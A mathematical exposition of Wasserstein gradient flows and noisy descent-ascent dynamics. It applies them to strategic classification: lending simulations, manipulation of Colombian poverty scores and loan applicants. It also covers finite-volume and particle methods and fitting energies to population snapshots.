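For quadratic attraction, W(u) = u²/2, the kernel expands to z²/2 + z′²/2 − zz′. The squares integrate to zero, which leaves −(∫z dχ)². The energy is therefore concave along mixtures, although it is displacement convex.

For the repulsion W(u) = −|u| with a single feature, the expression equals 2∫(F₁ − F₀)² dz, where F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative distribution functions. This energy is linearly convex and also displacement convex, though not strictly displacement convex. The shortest matching on a line keeps people in order, so the distance between any two of them changes linearly as they move, and so does the energy.

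With two features, people can pass around each other, and displacement convexity fails. Suppose half the population starts at each end of a diameter of a circle of radius 1, and the diameter then rotates by 60 degrees. People move in straight lines, so halfway through they are inside the circle and the two groups are 1.73 apart instead of 2. The energy is −0.5 at the start and end but −0.433 halfway.

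*Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (An and Wang, 2026) uses the kernel exp(−‖u‖²/2), which is linearly convex but not displacement convex, even with one feature. The kernel's curvature at zero is −1, so it pushes close neighbours apart.

| Kernel W(u) | Energy along mixtures | Energy as people move |
|---|---|---|
| ‖u‖²/2 | concave | convex |
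| −‖u‖²/2 | convex | concave |
| −‖u‖, one feature | convex | linear |
| −‖u‖, several features | convex | concave |
| exp(−‖u‖²/2) | convex | neither |

With noise, a population has at most one steady state if its energy is linearly convex. The first variation is constant at a steady state, so the energy has zero slope towards every other population. Strict convexity then makes the steady state the only minimizer. This is why the two-valley example of Monmarché and Reygner had only one steady state under quadratic repulsion, while attraction could produce three.

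Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, give a test for the stability of a steady state ρ∗ when the energy isn't linearly convex. Suppose that for some α₀ below α, every function g with mean zero under ρ∗ satisfies

∬W(z − z′) g(z) g(z′) dρ∗ dρ∗ ≥ −α₀ ∫g² dρ∗.

Then, under regularity conditions, the population returns to ρ∗ after a small disturbance. If some g violates the inequality even with α in place of α₀, there are starting populations arbitrarily close to ρ∗ that never converge to it.

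With quadratic attraction and one feature, the left side is −(∫zg dρ∗)², which can be as low as −∫g² dρ∗ times the variance of ρ∗. So the steady state is stable if its variance is below α and unstable if its variance is above α. In the two-valley example, the symmetric state has variance 0.676√α, which is below α exactly when α exceeds 0.457. The other two steady states disappear at this same value of α.

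Linear convexity can also give convergence from every starting point. Wang and Chizat recall that the flow of a linearly convex energy converges exponentially if a log-Sobolev inequality holds uniformly. This condition means that if each person's current incentives were held fixed, the population would settle at a guaranteed rate.

We can apply this to the congestion kernel b exp(−u²) with private cost a(z − z₀)². The earlier conditions required b < a. With noise, the energy is linearly convex for every b, and a standard perturbation bound gives a convergence rate of at least 2ae^(−b/α). This lower bound decreases exponentially as b grows. For a = α = 1 and b = 2, the rate is at least 0.27.

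### One equilibrium, but no common descent

The same idea shows that the lending game has only one equilibrium, however wide the reference is. When the population is always fully adapted, the learner descends a function G_d. Without interaction, G_d is strongly convex for logistic losses. Its gradient is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so the only equilibrium is the minimizer of G_d together with the population's response to it. This holds even for ordinary logistic regression, where λ_c cannot be positive unless the weights are bounded.

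If the loss isn't convex in x, the learner may need to randomize. Suppose that the learner and the population both have noise of weight α, and include their private terms in the payoff f. The energy

∬f dρ dμ + α∫μ log μ dx − α∫ρ log ρ dz

is strictly convex in μ and strictly concave in ρ along mixtures for every f. Under mild conditions, there is exactly one Nash equilibrium.

But a gradient flow moves mass through space instead of mixing distributions, so convexity along mixtures doesn't guarantee that the flow reaches this equilibrium. Wang and Chizat posed the question of convergence as an open problem at the 2024 Conference on Learning Theory. According to Seo and colleagues, Wang and Chizat asked whether noisy descent-ascent converges from every starting point, or at least from those near the equilibrium, and how fast.

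Researchers had proved global convergence only in special cases. One is when the noise is strong enough to overwhelm the coupling. Another is when the payoff is separable, meaning that it is a function of x plus a function of z, so each side follows its own gradient flow independently of the other. For payoffs that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in z, Conger et al. and Cai et al. proved convergence by the methods described earlier.

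Global convergence also holds when one side adapts much faster than the other. If the population is always at its best response, a noisy learner, like a noiseless one, follows the gradient flow of a single energy. This energy is linearly convex in μ, so the flow converges from any starting point if the log-Sobolev condition holds.

Lu proved in 2023 that both distributions converge in relative entropy when one side moves Γ times as fast as the other, for any finite speed ratio Γ that is large enough or small enough. In 2025 An and Lu extended the range of Γ with a coupling argument that gives convergence in Wasserstein-1 distance. Neither result covers every Γ, and the original open problem has Γ = 1.

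### Convergence near the equilibrium

In February 2026, Wang and Chizat proved that the flow converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium. They measure closeness by the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(ρ|ρ∗) = ∫(ρ/ρ∗ − 1)² dρ∗,

which is the mean squared relative error in the density. The rate depends on the Poincaré constant of the equilibrium, which is the largest c such that

∫g² dρ∗ ≤ (1/c)∫‖∇g‖² dρ∗

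for every g with mean zero under ρ∗. A large c means that a function can't vary much over the population without being steep somewhere that people are. For a normal distribution, c is one divided by the variance.

Let c be the smaller of the two sides' Poincaré constants, and let M be the largest size of the mixed derivative of f in x and z. For any ε between 0 and 1, if the sum of the two divergences starts below (αcε/2M)², it never exceeds

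(1 + M²/(αcε)²) e^(−2αc(1−ε)t)

times its initial value. The guaranteed rate can therefore be as close as we like to 2α times the smallest Poincaré constant, if the start is close enough. The curvature of f doesn't appear, although it affects c through the shape of the equilibrium.

Let g and h be the relative errors in the densities of the population and the learner. The divergence alone is not enough for the proof because the coupling f affects both errors, and its effects on the two divergences need not cancel. Wang and Chizat therefore first measure the errors in a negative Sobolev norm. For the population, the square of this norm is the smallest mean squared velocity that would change the density at the relative rate g. For small errors, this square is close to the squared Wasserstein-2 distance.

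Let Z be the sum of these squared norms for the two sides, and A the sum of the two divergences. The coupling adds 2∬fgh dρ∗ dμ∗ to the population's rate of change and subtracts the same amount from the learner's. This leaves

dZ/dt ≤ −2αA + 2MZ√A.

By the Poincaré inequality, A is at least cZ, so Z shrinks at a rate close to 2αc while the errors are small. Noise also reduces A, and the coupling can increase A only by an amount bounded in terms of Z, so A eventually shrinks too. For more general energies, Wang and Chizat prove instead that Z + γA decreases for a small weight γ.

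The Poincaré constant can be very small if the population splits. One example uses the lending loss, α = 0.1, and a reference with mean 0 and variance 0.1. With the learner fixed at x = 4.5, the population settles into two equal groups about 2.9 apart, and the density between them falls to about 1/85 of its peak. The Poincaré constant is about 0.035, compared with 10 for the reference. People settle within their group in about one unit of time, but an imbalance between the groups takes about 200 units to halve.

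The region the theorem covers also becomes tiny. For this loss, M is 0.75. Suppose the two groups are part of an equilibrium with a noisy learner whose Poincaré constant is no smaller than theirs. To guarantee half the full rate, the theorem requires a starting divergence below 1.4 millionths. Even if the learner started at its equilibrium, this would allow at most 0.06% of people to start in the wrong group. The condition is a sufficient one, and the flow may well converge from much further away.

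Another drawback of the chi-squared divergence is that it is infinite between a finite population, which is a set of points, and a smooth density. Seo and colleagues, who independently proved local convergence at about the same time, require only that the initial distribution be close to the equilibrium in Wasserstein-2 distance. They use features that wrap around, which makes the space bounded. Their result also covers N people interacting with N randomly drawn predictors. For a time that grows exponentially with N, the group approaches the equilibrium at a rate that doesn't depend on N, up to an error that shrinks as a power of N. After that, random fluctuations will eventually move the group away from the equilibrium.

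No positive Poincaré constant exists if the equilibrium density falls off as a power of distance, as the upper tail of incomes roughly does. For noisy two-player games with such tails, An and Wang proved that convergence near the equilibrium follows a power of time instead of an exponential. With one feature and a density that falls as |z|⁻⁸, the divergence shrinks nearly as fast as t^(−2.5) for suitable starts close to equilibrium. For every sufficiently late time, they also construct a start whose divergence is still at least of order t^(−3.5). If the reference distribution has a power-law tail and the reward grows linearly in z, as the log-loss does, no equilibrium exists, because e^(f/α) grows faster than any power of z.

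Wang and Chizat extend their theorem to several parties, where the two influences within each pair are exactly opposed. They also allow some deviation from exact opposition, up to a limit set by the noise. In the earlier linear example, inflated features hurt the learner with strength b and benefit the population with strength b′. If both sides have noise of weight α, the product of their standard deviations is 50α, and the limit is |b − b′| < 0.04. Displacement monotonicity gives the same limit because the private terms in this example are quadratic.

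### Convergence from distant starts

In April 2026, Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien answered the remaining part of the open problem by giving an example in which noisy descent-ascent cycles instead of converging. Their proof needs strong coupling, but they also simulated 500 points for each side at a moderate coupling strength of 1.5. With the same distribution of starting points in both runs, the points settled into a cycle when the entropy weight was 0.25, but spread into four clusters and came to rest when it was 0.5.

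Seo and colleagues note that the example can be adapted to features that wrap around, so unbounded space isn't the cause of the cycling. Stronger conditions on each side separately wouldn't guarantee convergence either. In a companion paper, Mourrat found that descent-ascent with finitely many variables can fail to converge even if each side's squared gradient is at least proportional to the gap between that side's current value and its best achievable value. This condition is the finite-dimensional counterpart of a log-Sobolev inequality.

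### A learner without noise

The local theorems assume noise for every player, but the lender in the strategic model has none. Removing the noise can eliminate the equilibrium. Suppose the learner in Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien's game must choose a single x. If x is positive, the population responds with a positive mean, and the learner's best response to that is negative. The reverse happens if x is negative. If x = 0, the population's mean is zero, but the learner would do better at √3 or −√3. So no single x can be part of an equilibrium.

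A lender with a convex loss doesn't have this problem, and the loss's curvature can replace noise in the argument for local convergence. We measure the learner's error by ‖x − x∗‖² and write H for the curvature of its average loss at equilibrium, including V₂. For small errors, the coupling still contributes equal and opposite amounts to the two sides. Noise shrinks the population's error and curvature shrinks the learner's, so distances fall at a rate of at least the smaller of αc and H. In the 2023 lending simulation, H is at least κ = 0.05. This calculation keeps only the leading terms, and a proof would also have to control the rest, as Wang and Chizat do for noisy players.

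Even then, a distant start might lead to a cycle. Take the payoff

f(z, x) = kxz + κx²/2 + z²/2 − z⁴/12,

which the learner lowers and the population raises. It is strongly convex in x, and the only equilibrium has x = 0 and, when the noise is weak, a population split equally between groups near √3 and −√3. By the leading-order calculation, this equilibrium is locally stable.

Now suppose everyone starts at the same z and there is no noise. If κ < 1 and k² > κ, the origin is the only resting point and it is unstable, while paths far from it turn back inward, so the system approaches a cycle. For large k, the cycle is nearly a circle of radius 2√(1 − κ), or 1.96 when κ = 0.04, and the mean of z² along it is about 1.92. As in the game of Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien, small differences between people shrink over each turn if this mean exceeds 1, so weak noise is unlikely to break up the cycle.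 The same population could therefore settle if it starts in two balanced groups, or keep cycling if it starts in one.

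## Simulations and the Colombian poverty score

The convergence theorems exclude many logistic classifiers, so much of the evidence about those classifiers comes from simulations. Conger and colleagues simulated a lender in 2023, and in 2024 they added experiments on Colombian poverty scores, loan applications and a rival retraining method. Only the Colombian experiment compares the model with how people actually responded to a score.

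### How one peak becomes two

In the 2023 lending simulation, only ineligible applicants respond, and the lender approves an applicant with probability 1/(1 + e^(x − 3z)), which equals one half when z = x/3. Conger and colleagues fixed α = 0.1 and κ = 0.05 and varied the relative speed of the lender and the applicants.

The distribution of ineligible applicants started with one peak and ended with two, one near the starting point and one beyond the threshold. The final shape was the same at every speed. When both sides moved at similar speeds, the peak beyond the threshold overshot its final size, but by less than when the population moved fast.

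People split into two groups because the reward is nearly flat well below the threshold and steep above it. One group collects near the reference mean, and the other collects far enough out that the pull of the reference balances the pull of the reward. Both groups appear in the steady-state formula. With α = 0.1, the reward multiplies the reference density by (1 + e^(3z − x))¹⁰. If the reference is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.1, as in the earlier example, expanding the tenth power gives a mixture of eleven normal distributions with means 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3. At x = 4.5, the first and last together have 82% of the weight.

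The sizes of the two groups are very sensitive to x, with about 99% of the population in the upper group at x = 4 and about 1% at x = 5. This sensitivity is why a fast population swings so widely while the lender adjusts, and it also makes a split a likely result of retraining. When nearly all ineligible applicants are approved, the lender gains by raising x, and when almost none are, it can often lower x to approve more of the eligible ones, so it tends to end up in the narrow range where the population divides.

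Conger and colleagues call this polarization. Unlike in most models of polarized opinion, no force draws similar people together, and everyone has the same reward and the same reference distribution. If we read the entropy term as noise, people occasionally change groups, so in the very long run everyone spends the same share of time in each group. The population's mean, x = 4.5, is a poor summary because it falls in the nearly empty gap between the groups.

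Some further runs used settings that the 2023 theorems did not cover. With two features, α = 0.5 and κ = 1, the population again developed two peaks, though that run stopped at t = 4. In another run, the eligible applicants could also respond, and they wanted the lender to classify them correctly. They moved up as the ineligible applicants moved up behind them, so honest applicants had to change their features just to remain distinguishable.

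One simulation with shared objectives included a kernel meant to draw people together. The responding population separated itself from the fixed one, which helped both sides, and its distribution looked stationary by t = 40. But the printed kernel, W = 1/(20(1 + z)), decreases with distance, so in the paper's equations it pushes people apart. The force is at most 0.05, so this error probably has little effect.

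The lender in these runs knew the whole population. When it instead estimated its gradient from samples, its path looked the same with 4 applicants per step as with 40, as long as both sides moved at the same speed. When the lender re-optimized completely at each step, the paths with 4 and 40 applicants differed noticeably, because complete re-optimization doesn't average out sampling errors the way small steps do.

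### What happened to the poverty scores

In the 1990s Colombia began giving families a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on a door-to-door census by each municipality. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance and, later, for several other programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that a sharp drop appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at 47 after municipal officials learned the formula, some time after July 1997.

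The urban records cover about 18 million people between 1994 and 2003. Camacho and Conover looked for municipalities where an unusually large share of families gave almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% had scores below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The recorded score usually matched the recorded answers, so most of the cheating must have changed the answers rather than the score.

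Economic change doesn't explain the drop, because household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, gave smooth distributions. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were close, which fits the idea that incumbents were trading eligibility for votes. There was weaker evidence that it was smaller where community organizations and newspapers monitored officials more closely.

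### The model of the scores

In their 2024 simulation, Conger and colleagues kept the cutoff at 47 throughout, so the experiment tests only how the population responds. They assumed that half of the population is strategic and starts from a normal distribution with mean 54 and variance 10. The other half never moves. A strategic family with score z receives the reward

1 − q(z) − 0.06z, where q(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(z − 47))).

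Here 1 − q is the probability that the classifier counts the family as qualified. The last term represents a general preference for lower scores. This term and the entropy weight of 0.1 are the same as in the earlier worked example without interaction.

The text uses the starting distribution as the reference distribution, but the printed formula for the energy contains plain entropy. The simulation must have used the reference distribution, because with plain entropy the preference for lower scores would make families' scores fall forever.

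The Gibbs formula gives the final distribution, which without the cutoff is again normal with mean 48 and variance 10. The cutoff multiplies the odds of a score well below 47, relative to one well above it, by about e¹⁰, or 22,000. This lowers the mean to about 43.9 and leaves fewer than 0.1% of the strategic families above 47. The density of these families' scores peaks near 45, then falls to about half its peak at 46 and about 1/80 of it at 47. So the model produces a steep drop, but about a point too low. A steeper logistic would move the drop closer to 47.

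This result is a fit rather than a forecast, because Conger and colleagues chose the functions in the energy so that its minimizer would match the 1998 scores. Some choice of functions can always produce such a match, since without interaction the reward α log(ρ₉₈/ρ̃) makes any smooth positive density ρ₉₈ the steady state. Their reward has only a few parameters, which makes the match somewhat more informative, but they set those parameters knowing the 1998 scores. A real test would be to fix the parameters and then predict scores for later years. Camacho and Conover have archived replication data for their article, which may make such a test possible.

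### Does the predicted rate hold?

Conger and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the simulation. The population's loss approached its final value at a rate of 0.00995 and the classifier's at 0.0102, and the Wasserstein-2 distance to the final state shrank at 0.0114. They had expected 0.01, the entropy weight divided by the variance of the reference.

The close agreement is misleading because the expected rate assumes that the reward has no adverse curvature (Λ₁ = 0 in the earlier notation), which is true of the linear term but not the logistic one. A logistic function of slope 2 has a second derivative of up to 0.385, so the curvature constant is 0.01 − 0.385 = −0.375, and the theorem guarantees nothing. A steeper logistic would move the drop closer to 47 but make the constant more negative, because the curvature grows with the square of the slope.

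The rate might still be right for another reason, so we can check it using the printed settings. A rate of 0.01 would halve the distance to the final state in 69 units of time. Strategic families above the cutoff drift towards 48, and the cutoff draws them in only once their scores fall to about 48.4. After that, they almost never go back above 48.4. If we assume that none do, about 60% of the strategic families are still above 48.4 after 69 units. These families alone put the population about 6 points from its final state in Wasserstein-2 distance. The distance started at about 10, so it hasn't halved.

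The same rough calculation explains the fitted rates. Both losses depend mainly on the share of families still above the cutoff, which eventually falls at a rate of about 0.011. This rate is close to 0.01 because the score towards which these families drift, 48, happens to be very near the cutoff. If the preference for lower scores were 0.03 instead of 0.06, they would drift towards 51 and the rate would be about half as large, but the formula would still give 0.01.

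For several hundred units of time, the squared distance is roughly proportional to this share, so the distance itself should shrink only about half as fast. The published rate of 0.0114 therefore appears to be for the squared distance. The population's loss suggests the same problem. If this loss is the energy, the theorem would guarantee a rate of at least 0.02, because energy gaps close twice as fast as distances.

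None of these rates says how fast the real scores changed, because the simulation doesn't tie its unit of time to months or years.

### Who moved the scores

The census interviewed most households only once, so its records don't show a family's score moving from 54 to 45. They show a change in the distribution of scores among the families interviewed each year. The continuity equation treats these yearly groups as one population whose scores change over time. That may describe the yearly distributions well enough, but the velocities in the equation don't correspond to anything a family did.

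An official who falsifies answers also has no reason to lower the score in small steps, since going from 54 to 50 still leaves the family above the cutoff. Choosing answers that bring the family just under the cutoff is closer to the best response in strategic classification, which also produces a sharp drop at the cutoff.

In the model, the incentives belong to the families. Camacho and Conover focus on politicians but mention that families also cheated, for example by hiding assets or by borrowing and lending children. A single reward and a single α can't reproduce a drop that varies with local elections. One could let the reward grow with the closeness of the election and α with the strength of local monitoring. The test would be whether the same two relationships fit every municipality.

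### Loan applicants who influence each other

The 2024 loan experiment starts from real application data with eleven features and follows 1,000 applicants. Ineligible applicants can change two features, their age and the number of times they have been at least 90 days late on a payment. They want a high probability of approval, and the reference distribution is again the starting one. Eligible applicants don't change their features. The lender retrains a linear classifier on all eleven features, but the applicants take 500 steps for each step the lender takes, so they have nearly always had time to respond before the lender updates again.

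Conger and colleagues compared two kernels:

- W(u) = −‖u‖ makes every pair of applicants repel each other with the same strength at any distance.
- W(u) = 4e^(−5‖u‖) − 2e^(−‖u‖/4) makes them repel each other strongly when they are less than about 0.78 apart in normalized units, and attract each other weakly beyond that.

The first kernel, which used repulsion alone, spread the applicants out, while the second held them together in a swarm. Overall accuracy was about the same with both. The researchers then divided the ineligible applicants by whether the classifier had initially approved or rejected them. With the first kernel, the classifier ended up approving 4% of the ineligible applicants it had initially rejected and 80% of those it had initially approved. With the second, these rates were 10% and 91%.

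| Ineligible applicants | Approved at the end, repulsion only | Approved at the end, with attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Initially rejected | 4% | 10% |
| Initially approved | 80% | 91% |

Both groups do better with the second kernel. The initially approved gain more in percentage points, but the initially rejected more than double their chances. In both cases an early error in an applicant's favour mostly persists, even though the lender keeps retraining.

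Whatever the sizes of the two groups, accuracy on ineligible applicants is between 6 and 11 points lower with the second kernel. Overall accuracy can therefore stay "about the same" only if the classifier does better on eligible applicants or if ineligible applicants are a small part of the sample. So a lender that monitors only overall accuracy could miss a shift of errors from eligible applicants to ineligible ones, which would cost it money if defaults are expensive.

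The size of the effect is less certain. If 50 of the applicants were ineligible and initially approved, the difference between 20% and 9% would have a standard error of about 7 points. The printed equation also sums the forces from all the other applicants, whereas the energy averages them. With constant repulsion and hundreds of applicants, the sum would far exceed any reward for approval, so the code probably uses the average.

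No convergence theorem covers this experiment, because neither kernel is convex and the approval probability lacks the required curvature for some applicants. The experiment also has weaknesses as a model of real borrowers. The researchers picked the two features because that pair gave the lowest classification loss, not because people can easily change them. People can lie about their age but can't change it, and lenders can usually check both features. The credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues used features that borrowers control more directly, such as how much of their credit they use.

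The researchers motivate the kernels by supposing that applicants share information about their applications and the outcomes. But both kernels depend only on the difference between two applicants' features, so an applicant reacts the same way to a neighbour whether or not that neighbour got a loan. The experiment shows that mutual influence can change who benefits from a classifier's errors, but not that sharing information has this effect.

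### A learner that tracks only the mean

The last experiment compares plain gradient descent with a method similar to the two-stage one of Miller and colleagues. It perturbs x at random, fits a linear relationship between x and the population's mean, and chooses the x that would be best if the population only shifted along that line.

This learner kept x near 0 throughout. Gradient descent moved x to the right as a second group formed in the population, and ended with a lower loss, −1.89. An error rate or a log-loss can't be negative, so this figure must include other terms or use another sign convention, and it is meaningful only in comparison with the other run. Conger and colleagues attribute the result to the population's split into two groups. The mean-based method accounts for the change in the average but not for the second group, so it underestimates the damage that group does.

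The earlier lending example shows how large this error can be. At x = 4.5, half of the ineligible applicants are near 0 and half near 3, and the lender's average loss on them is 2.17. If we replace them with a single group with the same mean and the original spread, the estimated loss is 0.80, because that group is at the threshold, where each mistake is small.

The straight line also causes an error unrelated to ignoring the distribution's shape. Suppose the learner tries values of x between 3.9 and 4.1. The mean falls from 2.96 to 2.90, so the fitted line predicts a mean of about 2.6 at x = 5. The actual mean there is 0.06, because almost everyone has returned to the lower group. The learner would conclude that a stricter threshold barely reduces gaming, when it would nearly eliminate it. A curved model of the mean could correct this error without describing the rest of the distribution,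 if the learner tried a wider range of x. The 2024 comparison doesn't separate the two errors.

### Was it a fair comparison?

The two-stage method assumes that the population shifts without changing shape. It failed on a simulated population that splits in two, where retraining won. On the credit simulator of Perdomo and colleagues, where everyone shifts by the same vector, it beat retraining when people responded weakly. The failure shows that the assumption matters, but it doesn't establish which method is better in general.

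The assumption of a pure shift also has some basis. According to *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022), such shifts also occur in strategic classification, for example with a linear reward and a quadratic cost. Under a logistic reward with a steep threshold, people near the threshold respond differently from people far from it, so a pure shift is a poor approximation.

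A stronger competitor would keep learning as it deploys new parameters. In *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024), the learner fits the mean of the affected class as a function of the parameters deployed so far, and refits after every step. Its gradient includes the direct effect of changing x and the effect through the population's response. As x moved, refitting would at least show that the old slope was wrong, although the learner would still treat the two groups as one. The obvious experiment would compare this method, the original one and plain gradient descent on a population that shifts, one that splits, and several in between.

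The Colombian scores favour modelling the whole distribution rather than just its mean. Shifting a smooth distribution can't create a sudden drop at 47, so a method that tracks only the mean would have missed the clearest sign of manipulation. But the scores don't favour the gradient flow over best responses, which also produce a drop.

### Convergence where the theorem doesn't apply

The run with gradient descent also converged without meeting the theorem's condition. The penalty on the learner has curvature 0.05, the pull toward the reference has curvature 1, and the reward has adverse curvature of up to 1.483, so λ_c = min(0.05, 1 − 1.483) = −0.483. Both losses approached their final values at a rate of 0.192. In a coupled system, both sides usually converge at the rate of the disturbance that decays most slowly, so the two equal rates aren't independent evidence of convergence.

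Conger and colleagues point out that λ_c depends on the worst curvature anywhere, which matters little if few people are there. In a population with two groups, most people are away from the threshold, where the logistic function is nearly straight. *Local Exponential Stability of Mean-Field Langevin Descent–Ascent in Wasserstein Space* (2026) gives another explanation for convergence near an equilibrium: when both sides have noise, entropy locally supplies the displacement convexity that the payoff lacks. But the learner in the simulation has no noise, and a run from one starting point can't show whether runs from distant points would also converge.

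## Computing the flow and estimating it from data

With normal distributions and linear rewards, the flow reduces to equations for a mean and a variance. A normal distribution doesn't stay normal under a logistic reward, so Conger and colleagues had to compute whole distributions for their simulations. In their 2024 work they used a finite-volume method, except in the loan experiment, where they followed individual applicants.

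### Dividing the features into cells

A finite-volume method divides the feature axis into cells of width Δz and stores the density ρᵢ of people in each cell i. In the simplest version, each time step begins by computing the first variation ξᵢ = J + α log(ρ/ρ̃) + W∗ρ in every cell. The velocity at the boundary between cells i and i + 1 is then

u = −(ξᵢ₊₁ − ξᵢ)/Δz.

The flow across the boundary is uρᵢ if u is positive, because people cross from the left, and uρᵢ₊₁ if u is negative, because they cross from the right. Each cell's density changes by its net inflow times Δt/Δz. For example, suppose cells are one point wide, the cell just above a score of 48 holds 12% of households, and the velocity at 48 is −0.05. In one unit of time, 0.6% of all households cross into the cell below.

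The total population stays constant because whatever leaves one cell enters its neighbour. Densities stay nonnegative if the time step is too short for a cell to lose more people than it holds. If the predictor is fixed and the time steps are short, the energy falls, because people always cross a boundary towards the lower ξ. *A Finite-Volume Method for Nonlinear Nonlocal Equations with a Gradient Flow Structure* (2014) presents a scheme with these properties for one and two features, and the scheme allows for interaction between people.

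The entropy term makes fine grids slow to simulate. Unless the method solves a system of equations at every step, the time step can't be much longer than Δz²/(2α). With α = 0.1 and cells a tenth of a point wide, this is 0.05, so simulating 700 units of time takes 14,000 steps. Halving the cell width doubles the number of cells and quadruples the number of steps.

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With 100 cells per feature, two features need 10,000 cells, and the eleven features in the loan data would need 10²². The ineligible applicants in that experiment change only two features, but a grid over those two would not be enough. The chance of approval depends on all eleven features, so two applicants in the same cell could face different forces.

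### Following a sample of people

A particle method avoids the grid by simulating N people. With opposed objectives, for which J = −f, one version runs as follows:

```
draw z[1], ..., z[N] from the initial population
choose the initial predictor x

repeat for each time step of length h:
    for each person i:
        drift  = -∇J(z[i], x) + α ∇log ρ̃(z[i])
        others = -(1/N) * sum over k of ∇W(z[i] - z[k])
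        noise  = sqrt(2αh) * standard normal draw
        new[i] = z[i] + h * (drift + others) + noise
    slope = (1/N) * sum over i of ∇ₓf(z[i], x) + ∇V₂(x)
    x = x - c * h * slope
    z = new
```

The number c sets how fast the learner retrains relative to how fast the population changes. The calculations for the drift and the noise grow in proportion to N, but the interaction term requires comparing every pair of people. The 1,000 applicants in the loan experiment require a million comparisons per step, or half as many if the kernel is symmetric. Since the applicants take 500 steps for each step of the lender, a single update of the classifier needs up to 500 million comparisons. Some kernels don't require pairwise comparisons. Quadratic attraction, for example, depends only on the population mean, so its calculations also grow in proportion to N.

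Long time steps also distort the result. In the poverty-score example, the pull towards the reference has strength 0.01 per point and the correct final variance is 10. With time steps of h = 10, the simulated variance settles at 10/(1 − 0.05), or about 10.5, because the simulation applies the pull only once per step.

### Error from a finite sample

Conger and colleagues prove their convergence theorems for an infinite population and use particles only to approximate it. When the private cost has curvature λ > 0 and W is convex, a standard pairing argument bounds the error of this approximation. Give each simulated person an imaginary partner who gets the same random shocks but feels the force of the true population instead of the sample. The forces on the two differ by about s/√N, where s is the root-mean-square force between two people, while the curvature pulls them together at the rate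 λ. The root-mean-square gap between partners therefore never exceeds

s/(λ√N).

In the poverty-score example with attraction w = 0.01, s is at most 0.045 and λ is 0.01, so with 1,000 people this error stays below 0.14 points at all times. The argument also covers a learner with opposed objectives if λ_c is positive. If the curvature is negative, it allows the error to grow exponentially.

The partners are only a sample. Among 1,000 households with a variance of 10, the mean has a standard error of 0.1 points, and a share of 38% below the cutoff has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Errors in averages like these shrink as 1/√N regardless of the number of features, so particles suit a learner that uses only an average gradient. The whole distribution is harder to estimate. With d > 2 features, the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its distribution typically shrinks only as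 N^(−1/d), so with eleven features, halving it takes about 2,000 times as many people.

### Fitting an energy to snapshots

A lender doesn't know the energy that drives its applicants. It has snapshots, such as the features of each month's applicants, and usually can't follow one person from one to the next. The task is to find a potential V, an entropy weight α and a kernel W that together produce a flow passing through the snapshots. The potential V combines the effect of the score with the pull of the reference.

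Suppose, for example, that there is no noise and that all borrowers have a card use of 90% at t = 0 and 60% at t = 0.69. The potential ½(z − 0.3)², which pulls borrowers towards 30%, fits these two snapshots. So does (z − 0.5)², which pulls them towards 50% and is twice as strong for a given distance. A third snapshot at t = 1.39 distinguishes the two potentials, because card use is then 45% under the first and 52.5% under the second.

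The usual methods match people in consecutive snapshots by optimal transport and treat each matched move as one Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto step. If the snapshots are far apart, this replaces a curved path with a straight line. Heinonen, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein Residuals*, instead fit the path and the energy together. Their method, called stitching, minimizes

r ∫ (average of ‖v + ∇δG/δρ‖² over ρₜ) dt + Σₖ D(ρ at time tₖ, snapshot k).

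The first term, with weight r, is zero exactly when the path is a gradient flow of G. The second penalizes mismatch with the data, usually through the likelihood of each snapshot. Both are needed. Many paths pass through the snapshots, so the second term alone doesn't determine the path. The first term alone can be made zero by a population that never moves and an energy that is zero everywhere.

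A set of moving points represents the path, and the density is made up of smooth bumps, one around each point. Small neural networks represent V and W. An optimizer adjusts the networks and the positions of all points at all times together, so it never has to simulate the flow. When computing the entropy, Heinonen and colleagues leave each point's own bump out of the density at that point. If it were included, the other points would exert almost no force on an isolated point, and the points would collapse into the valleys of V.

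The first term is only a penalty, so the fitted path may not be exactly a gradient flow. Computing the entropy and interaction terms again requires comparing every pair of points. There is no proof that the estimate converges as the number of points grows.

### How accurate the fits are

Heinonen and colleagues tested recovering V and W together on 310 simulated particles in a plane, where V had a ring-shaped valley and the kernel W drew the particles into clusters. From 201 snapshots, they recovered V with a squared correlation of 0.84 and W with 0.81. A method based on the Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto step scored 0.04 and 0.72, and took 69 minutes instead of 4. The test was favourable because the data came from the kind of flow that their method assumes. A squared correlation also does not measure the scale of V, which determines how strongly people respond.

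The main test on real data uses about 17,000 human embryonic stem cells, measured in five snapshots over 27 days and reduced to five coordinates. Each measurement comes from different cells, as each month's applications may come from different people. *Simulation-Free Learning of Population Dynamics with Wasserstein Lagrangian Residuals* (2026) repeats the test and adds a method called Double-Stitch, which fits a law for acceleration instead of velocity:

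acceleration = −friction × velocity − ∇δG/δρ.

This law reduces to a gradient flow on a slower time scale when friction is strong, but a population can overshoot and oscillate when friction is weak. The table gives the average Wasserstein-1 distance between predicted and held-out cells for each method, all trained on other cells from the same five snapshots.

| Potential | Best method based on Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto steps | Stitching, as published | Stitching, repeated | Double-Stitch |
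|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Changes with time | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.581 | 0.555 |

Stitching clearly improves on the older methods when the potential is fixed. When the potential can change with time, the advantage disappears in the repeated run, which started from different initial paths. Adding acceleration helps little on these cells.

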